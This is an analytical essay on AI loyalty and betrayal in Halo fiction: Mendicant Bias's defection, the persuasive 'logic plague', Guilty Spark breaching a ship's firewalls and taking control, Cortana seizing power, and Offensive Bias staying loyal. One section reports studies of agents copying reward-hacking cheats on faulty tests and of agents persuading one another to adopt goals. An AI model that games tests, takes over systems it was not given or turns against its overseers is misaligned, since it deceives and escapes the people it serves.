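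Chakas shows that a person can accept a grievance without joining in revenge for it. The Forerunners defeated his ancestors, stripped humanity of its technology and experimented on the people around him. Although he has come to resent them bitterly, and Mendicant Bias truthfully reminds the humans of what they suffered, he decides to help the Forerunners (p. 317).

### The logs and the 43 years

According to Halopedia, the Forerunners received logs of Mendicant Bias's conversations throughout the 43 years but did not intervene, because they assumed that the AI would automatically fulfil its objective and destroy its opponent. If so, they had a chance to stop its defection but ignored the evidence.

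This story does not come from Bear. Halopedia cites pages 188 and 189 of the *Halo Encyclopedia*, a guide published in 2009, two years before *Cryptum*. The guide may have built on the line in the terminals where the AI remarks that its makers could have decided from its data alone. The story is hard to fit into the novels, where the ring goes missing soon after the Primordial comes aboard. Reports from the lost ring should have helped the Forerunners find it. The reports might have gone secretly to the Master Builder, since, according to Halopedia, he had Chakas delivered to the ring for his experiments, but *Cryptum* suggests that he was searching for it too.

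The figure of 43 years fits the later official dates, though partly because it was used to work out the timeline. GrimBrother One (2015), in *Canon Fodder*, a column on the official Halo website, set the firing of the Array at 97,445 BCE. To date the test at Charum Hakkor, Halopedia's *97,495 BCE* takes at least seven years between *Cryptum* and the firing and adds the 43 years of the ring's absence, citing page 244 of *Cryptum* and page 192 of *Primordium*. The total is 50 years, so a conversation of 43 years necessarily fits inside it. Better support comes from Halopedia's *97,452 BCE*, which uses the birth year that the 2022 *Halo Encyclopedia* gives for Bornstellar. He is "barely twelve" in *Cryptum*, which also puts the book seven years before the firing.

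However, the 43.3 years of study described in the terminals take up the ring's whole absence. In *Primordium*, researchers study the Primordial for some time before the AI takes over, and after the AI changes sides, it and the Primordial run the ring together. Either the conversation was shorter than the terminals indicate, or it continued after Mendicant Bias had changed sides. Halopedia states in one place that the AI had already gone rogue 43 years before the Didact woke, which would put the betrayal near the start of the conversation.

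### How the novel changes the 2007 story

The most important change in *Primordium* is what convinces Mendicant Bias to betray the Forerunners. In the 2007 terminals, the Flood's collective mind wins it over with an argument about evolution. It acts for the future of the universe and doesn't care where its makers' authority comes from. In the novel, it talks to a single captive, cares most about where authority comes from, and acts for the sake of its oldest makers, the Precursors. The novel's argument is stronger because it rests on a fact the AI can check, whereas the terminals hardly mention the Precursors.

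The novels make the AI much older than the terminals do and have it fight its makers for several years, whereas in the terminals it defects just before the last battle. When a reader asked about these inconsistencies in May 2012, Bear answered in the *Greg Bear Discussion Board Archives*, "let's just say there are two Didacts". That helps explain the inconsistencies in the letters between the Didact and the Librarian, but it doesn't explain why the AI's motive changed.

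The franchise's explanation, that Mendicant Bias tampered with the terminals, accounts for some of the omissions. An AI seeking forgiveness from a human soldier would have good reason to omit what it did to humans on the ring. It had less reason to hide the Precursors, because obedience to an older master is a better excuse than a poor argument about evolution. Bear also raises doubts about the terminals in the novel, where the leader of a human science team remarks that their dialogues "may themselves be questionable" in light of new testimony from Chakas (p. 340), who is also an unreliable witness.

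### Chakas and 343 Guilty Spark

Chakas tells his story 100,000 years later, as a damaged monitor aboard a human ship, the *Rubicon*. Losing Forthencho had injured his body beyond recovery, so the IsoDidact had his mind transferred into a machine, along with Forthencho and many other ancient humans. During the transfer, Chakas and the IsoDidact questioned the Primordial. It said that the Flood had no true cure and could choose whether to infect someone. If that is true, the Master Builder had tortured people in search of an immunity they didn't have, because the Flood had simply chosen to spare them. The Primordial also told the IsoDidact that his task was to kill it, so "that another may be freed". He killed it in anger, and *Silentium* reveals that its mind survived in the Gravemind.

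Players of the games know the monitor as 343 Guilty Spark, the fussy caretaker of a Halo, who turns on the humans he has been helping. The link came from a planning discussion. Bear's daughter Chloe had suggested giving the Forerunner hero a human sidekick. According to Halopedia, Frank O'Connor of 343 Industries was sceptical until he thought of turning the sidekick into Guilty Spark.

In Bear's opening pages, the monitor tells the *Rubicon*'s science team, "Since you are the true Reclaimers, I must obey." He answers their questions, but while he talks he keeps breaking through the ship's firewalls to read its records of human history and fossils. When he finishes, he appears to shut down, and the commander has him thrown into space. By then he has copied himself into the ship's systems. He takes control and sets off with the crew to find the Librarian, who he believes is still alive.

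He obeys the humans, but only very narrowly. He tells them the story they asked for, but he also interferes with their ship, which their request did not forbid. Like the Librarian's ancilla in *Cryptum*, he serves the people in front of him while working for somebody else. He explains that he wants to find his old friends.

The humans on the ring had less freedom in one way, since the geas acts on their desires before they have any reasons to weigh. Yet Vinnevra could tell that the pull was leading her into harm, and she could fight it. Chakas rejected the revenge that the old warriors wanted. According to Halopedia, Forerunner scholars suspected that the Precursors had put a geas on the Forerunners too, but if they had, it did not prevent the rebellion.

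Chakas's search for the Librarian is harder to judge. She marked him in infancy with a geas, a set of commands meant to serve her plans, and 100,000 years later, without his human body, he steals a ship to look for her. He may be acting out of friendship or under what remains of her command, and he might not be able to tell which. In the later novel *Halo: Renegades* (2019), he finds a stored copy of her personality under Mount Kilimanjaro and asks for his friends back. She tells him that they are at peace and persuades him to let them go, but she refuses to apologise for the geas, which she considers necessary for the greater good.

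## Silentium (2013) and after: the logic plague, the loyal AI and the trial

In *Primordium*, a captive persuades one AI to change sides. *Silentium*, set in the last years of the war, calls this kind of persuasion the logic plague, and almost every Forerunner AI succumbs to it. Bear tells much of the story through the records of Catalog, a corps of near-identical, partly mechanical investigators who gather evidence for the Juridicals, the Forerunners' legal caste. One of their cases is the attack on the capital. In an early chapter, reproduced in WikiHalo's *Halo : Silentium/Extraits*, Catalog states that Mendicant Bias killed most of the Council with a Halo, "possibly at the instigation of the Master Builder", so the Juridicals still think the AI may have been following orders.

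### How the plague works

The logic plague is a philosophical corruption rather than an ordinary computer virus, according to Halopedia's *Logic plague*, which cites pages 34 and 35 of the novel. The Gravemind picks facts and arguments that build on what a particular mind already values and will lead it to act in a certain way. Because ancillas behave as the Mantle requires, the Gravemind tells them that the Forerunners nearly exterminated the Precursors, and that the Flood is what the Precursors have become. It proves this with information from deep inside the Domain, which ancillas revere as much as Forerunners do.

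The more seriously an ancilla takes the Mantle, the more reason it now seems to have to turn on its masters. Making ancillas more devoted to Forerunner doctrine would therefore not have protected against betrayal.

The argument leaves out what the Flood wants. In *Silentium*, the Gravemind vows that everything it creates will suffer, with "No more will. No more freedom." This is hard to reconcile with the painless union that the Primordial had promised. The Gravemind also no longer intends the Mantle for anyone, so an ancilla that defects for the sake of the Mantle joins an enemy that has given it up.

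In May 2013 a reader, Sean Meade, asked Bear in the *Greg Bear Discussion Board Archives* what the logic plague was. Meade pointed out that Catalog passes it on like computer code, but that Mendicant Bias "made a choice". Bear replied that Meade had answered his own questions, and added that conversation and knowledge "can be predatory as well as cooperative, no?"

### From conversation to contagion

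The Flood gets better at this as it grows. According to Halopedia, each new body adds to its intelligence, and by the end of the war its planet-sized Key Minds can match any Forerunner AI (p. 215).

The plague begins to spread when the Gravemind captures a Catalog, one of the Juridicals' investigators, hides self-replicating code in its memory and sends it home. The code spreads to other Catalogs and to AIs through the captured Catalog's speech patterns (p. 177). The Juridicals have to shut down their network, which stops every legal proceeding in Forerunner space (p. 190), presumably including the inquiry into who was behind the attack on the capital.

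Later, any Flood creature, infected machine or network can pass on the plague without conversation. Bear shows this in a chapter made of five fragments about battle tactics. The first describes a brilliant plan by a commander named Falchion. The plan succeeds until the fragment's last paragraph, where the final step proves impossible because the AIs needed for it have joined the Flood. By the last fragment, the network that holds these records is becoming infected.

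Bear uses "logic plague" for two different things. Mendicant Bias heard reasons, checked some of them and decided. An ancilla infected with self-replicating code may never get the chance to weigh any reasons, so it is much harder to blame. Calling both a plague also suits the Forerunners, much as calling Mendicant Bias rampant did, because it lets them avoid answering the reasons for its betrayal.

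### The Ur-Didact

The plague also reaches the original Didact, whom the Master Builder had left to die. He is aboard a derelict ship with a Catalog when the Gravemind captures them both. Afterwards he describes the encounter as "a deep, burning brand" and refuses to repeat what he learned (pp. 167–168). Catalog then drugs him to make him go on.

The Gravemind releases him on purpose. He doesn't join the Flood, and he still wants the Forerunners to survive and keep the Mantle. But he now means to destroy every species that might ever challenge them. He uses the Composer to turn his own soldiers into robotic Knights, and when he runs short of soldiers, he does the same to the humans the Librarian had sheltered on a Halo. He argues that machines are safe because the Flood can only infect living tissue, but by then the logic plague has turned most of the Forerunners' machines against them.

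The Ur-Didact is harder to detect than a converted ancilla, which changes sides openly, because he goes on serving the cause he always served. Some Forerunner commanders want him to lead them. The Master Builder wins them back by revealing that the Ur-Didact had brought him a cruel message from the Gravemind, which had absorbed the Master Builder's family. The Librarian later realises that her husband's plan, in which nobody will ever again rise against the Forerunners, closely copies the Gravemind's. She seals him away on the artificial world Requiem, hoping that long exposure to the Domain will heal him.

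It is unclear how much of this is persuasion. The Gravemind told him true things about the Precursors, but it also tortured him, and he had long hated humans. His case fits the idea of turning a mind through its existing values, but it is weaker evidence of what argument alone can do.

### The defences

The Forerunners first tried to repair infected ancillas with software. This achieved little because there was no fixed piece of code to remove, so they began destroying ships and their AIs at the first sign of infection (p. 215). This can slow an outbreak, but it also deprives the Forerunners of ships they need.

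According to Halopedia, the Forerunners' most effective defence was compartmentalisation, giving each ancilla only the knowledge its work required. In *Halo 3*, 343 Guilty Spark says that his makers "wisely limited" what he knew about other installations in case the Flood ever captured him. In *Silentium*, the same precaution erases much of his memory as the Array fires, including his human life as Chakas. Compartmentalisation doesn't stop the Flood from winning an ancilla over, but it leaves the ancilla with less to betray than Mendicant Bias, who had controlled the whole Array.

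A further defence, the quarantine of dangerous questions, comes from outside the novels. According to WikiHalo's *Catalog (Waypoint)*, 343 Industries ran an account on its forums in 2014 as a surviving Catalog, whose posts Kenneth Peters wrote. In Halopedia's *Catalog/Archive* (2014), a reader asks whether humans are worthy of the Mantle or must first pass a test. Catalog raises an alarm, reports that the query "contains logic plague markers", quarantines the process and reboots.

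The joke fits the novel. In the first chapter, a Juridical asks the Domain's guardian for records about the Precursors and possible crimes against the Mantle. The guardian replies that this region has long been sealed and that even the head of the Juridicals can't open it. Late in the war, the quarantine makes sense, because a question might carry the plague. But the Forerunners had closed the subject long before that, which left their ancillas with no answer ready. The Didact's silence about what the Primordial told him had the same effect.

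Real AI agents show a milder contagion than the logic plague, though neither Bear nor Sumer Vaid makes the comparison. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, and told them not to cheat. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% of those who saw in a shared record that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat. Even when an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of the 172 agents who saw a cheat went on to cheat themselves.

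Unlike the logic plague, the cheating did not seem to spread by persuasion. A message from the cheater recommending the cheat made no difference, so the agents seem to have picked up a method and a sense that cheating was allowed, rather than a new allegiance. The habit often carried over to a second problem in the same conversation, but it largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test all 84 times. A closer parallel is *Mind Viruses* (2026), by Papadopoulos, Shah, Zimmerman and Lindsey, in which agents persuade one another to adopt goals and ideologies. These ideas failed to spread to agents that had been explicitly warned about them, whereas the Forerunners relied on secrecy.

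### Offensive Bias

The Forerunners still needed an AI that could match Mendicant Bias, so they built Offensive Bias, another of the Contender class, to fight it. In a passage quoted in Halopedia's *Offensive Bias*, the IsoDidact, who can do little more than hope that the new AI is uncorrupted, calls it "a servant greater than its masters, and, I hope, untainted".

Offensive Bias fights its first great battle at the greater Ark and suffers a disastrous defeat. It fires the one Halo there on the Master Builder's orders, but Mendicant Bias has millions of ships and the star roads, enormous Precursor structures that the Flood has reactivated. These forces destroy both the Halo and the Ark. Offensive Bias escapes with a few warships to the lesser Ark, the last refuge, where the IsoDidact is preparing to fire the remaining rings.

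There Mendicant Bias sends Offensive Bias a coded signal, promising to destroy the Ark and inviting it to join Mendicant Bias and survive. Offensive Bias reports the message to the IsoDidact at once, in lines from *Silentium* collected on Halopedia's *Offensive Bias/Quotes* page. It says it is mentioning the offer in case the IsoDidact still doubts that it is free of the plague. "I am still here, still with you, Didact," it says, and awaits instructions.

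Offensive Bias's report of the offer is reassuring but proves little, because a converted AI could report an offer to win trust. Offensive Bias then provides better evidence by sharing all its processes with the Ark's command centre, though the Forerunners would still need to understand what they saw. Its actions in the battle prove its loyalty.

Offensive Bias never says why it stays loyal. It doesn't dispute the Flood's account of the Precursors or defend the Forerunners' right to the Mantle. Halopedia describes it as seemingly less creative and independent than Mendicant Bias, which suggests that its makers secured its loyalty by giving it less freedom. But the *Halo 3* terminals show that it has opinions of its own. In Terminal 6, a log it keeps during the final battle, it worries that later generations will see its creators' sacrifice as a crime, and resolves to get the facts to them.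 It also agrees with Mendicant Bias that only annihilation will defeat the Flood.

Nothing shows that Offensive Bias's loyalty rests on a different foundation from the one Mendicant Bias started with. Both were built to serve the Forerunners against the Flood. Offensive Bias stayed loyal, but its test was much easier than the one Mendicant Bias failed. It had less independence and a narrower task, and nobody had left it alone with the Primordial for decades. Mendicant Bias also tempted it poorly, offering survival and partnership instead of an argument about duty.

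### The final battle

The log in Terminal 6 counts down to the firing of the Array. More than eleven hours before the firing, Mendicant Bias breaks through the last defensive line exactly where Offensive Bias expected, because "Rage has made it predictable". Mendicant Bias has 4,802,019 ships and the defenders have about 11,000, a ratio of 436.6 to 1. But only 1.8% of Mendicant Bias's ships are warships, and only 2.4% of those, or about 2,000, are capital ships. According to Halopedia's *Battle of the Maginot Sphere*, Mendicant Bias has no star roads this time.

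Offensive Bias only has to keep the enemy away from the Ark until the rings fire. Mendicant Bias opens by sending 1,784,305 leisure craft, more than the defenders have the weapons to target, so that some of the Flood on board will get through and capture Forerunner ships. The defenders avoid boarding for three and a half hours. When the Flood boards one ship, that ship rams an incoming vessel, killing its own crew and more than 30,000 Flood. The attacks grow heavier for another four hours.

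Then the Array fires and kills the crews on both sides. Mendicant Bias can't directly control most of its ships, which depended on their Flood crews. Offensive Bias has planned for this moment. It can steer nearly all its own ships, including some that the Flood had captured, and it can use them ruthlessly now that it has no crews to protect. It defeats Mendicant Bias within two minutes, separates it into its component minds and delivers the core to the Ark.

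The plan assumed that its own crews would die. Offensive Bias notes that, if their fate were not already settled, it would put their chance of survival at 1 in 1,960,000. In *Silentium*, Offensive Bias leaves the decision to fire with the IsoDidact, asks him whether to delay and announces the last point at which he can abort. Its obedience helps to kill nearly all thinking life in the galaxy. That was probably better than a Flood victory, but not because the AI was loyal. Before the firing, the IsoDidact asks Guilty Spark whether he would do it if the choice were his, and gets no answer.

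### The trial

Bear told what happened to Mendicant Bias in "Rebirth", an audio epilogue that readers unlocked on the official website with symbols from the novel's chapter headings. A second code, released days later, unlocked another five minutes of audio, which contained the trial. The 2014 edition of *Silentium* includes the text.

Bear wrote it with his daughter Chloe. The recording and the publisher's description at Powell's give the co-author a different first name, but Halopedia's *Rebirth* says that Chloe Bear changed her name after the recording. The *Biography* on Bear's website and his GeekWire obituary name his two children as Chloe and Alexandra, so the credits almost certainly refer to the same person.

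Riser, one of Bornstellar's human guides in *Cryptum*, watches machines drag a coffin-like block towards a tomb in the Ark's artificial desert. The IsoDidact charges Mendicant Bias with having "colluded with the greatest enemy of the Mantle". Mendicant Bias answers, "Those who pass judgment should first judge themselves." The IsoDidact replies that he chose a lesser evil to fight a greater one, but that Mendicant Bias had no such excuse and had brought matters to this point.

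When Mendicant Bias asks why he has spared it, he says it is there for sentencing and its knowledge of the Flood may be useful if the parasite returns. He will bury it with its processes frozen into a single thought, "absolution". The AI says it will serve as a monument to the Forerunners' sins. Then it declares itself penitent and accepts the sentence, hoping for a chance to redeem itself. As its lights go out, it calls the thought "atonement" instead.

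This is a very poor trial. The IsoDidact is both judge and enemy commander, he calls no witnesses, and nobody mentions the Master Builder, although the Juridicals had meant to examine his part in the attack on the capital. The charge also depends on the Mantle belonging to the Forerunners, which Mendicant Bias had come to doubt. Mendicant Bias's reply about the Forerunners judging themselves is fair, since the IsoDidact has just fired the Array, but it doesn't answer the charge.

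Mendicant Bias's sentence makes its remorse harder to assess. The AI says it is penitent before the IsoDidact locks its thoughts, so unless it was telling its judge what he wanted to hear, the lock didn't create the feeling. But when it offers to help the Master Chief in *Halo 3*, it has supposedly spent 100,000 years unable to think about anything else. The IsoDidact also says the Forerunners can never again allow it any latitude, yet it could hardly help against a returning Flood without some.

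### Later Halo works

The plague is one possible explanation for why Cortana, the human AI who helps the Master Chief in the games, later seizes power. In *Halo 3* and the short story "Human Weakness", the Gravemind holds her captive, torments her with its victims' memories and offers her infinite life, knowledge and companionship. In *Halo 5: Guardians* (2015), she claims the Mantle for AIs and imposes peace on the galaxy by force. A 2018 version of Halopedia's *Logic plague* suggested that the plague had taken hold late, but called this unconfirmed. Her followers have a simpler motive. Human AIs of her kind eventually think themselves to death, and in a passage from the novel *Halo: Outcasts* quoted in Alex Wakeford's 2024 *Canon Fodder* column, one of them joins her because she promises a cure through the Domain. A 2026 anthology announced on Halo Waypoint returns to these followers after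 her death.

In Kelly Gay's novel *Halo: Epitaph* (2024), the Ur-Didact gets the time in the Domain that the Librarian had wanted for him. The Array destroys the Domain in *Silentium*, but in *Epitaph* the Domain is damaged and recovers. Wakeford's column describes the logic plague as an attack on "the very building blocks of consciousness", which is broader than persuasion. According to the column, the Domain gave the Ur-Didact a place to confront and examine his life rather than actively curing him. Halopedia's current article adds that the Composer burns the plague out of any living being it digitises.

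Offensive Bias, which seemed to have less freedom than Mendicant Bias, also returns in *Epitaph*. It watches over Mendicant Bias's tomb, calls Mendicant Bias both "foe and family" and celebrates its contrition. According to Halopedia, the Forerunners later sent Offensive Bias to another Halo to guard the Xalanyn, a species that had mysteriously survived the Array, and it sat on the tribunal that decided their fate. The Master Chief and the AI Joyeuse see a record of that trial, probably in Gay's *Halo: Edge of Dawn* (2025), where Joyeuse takes her name.
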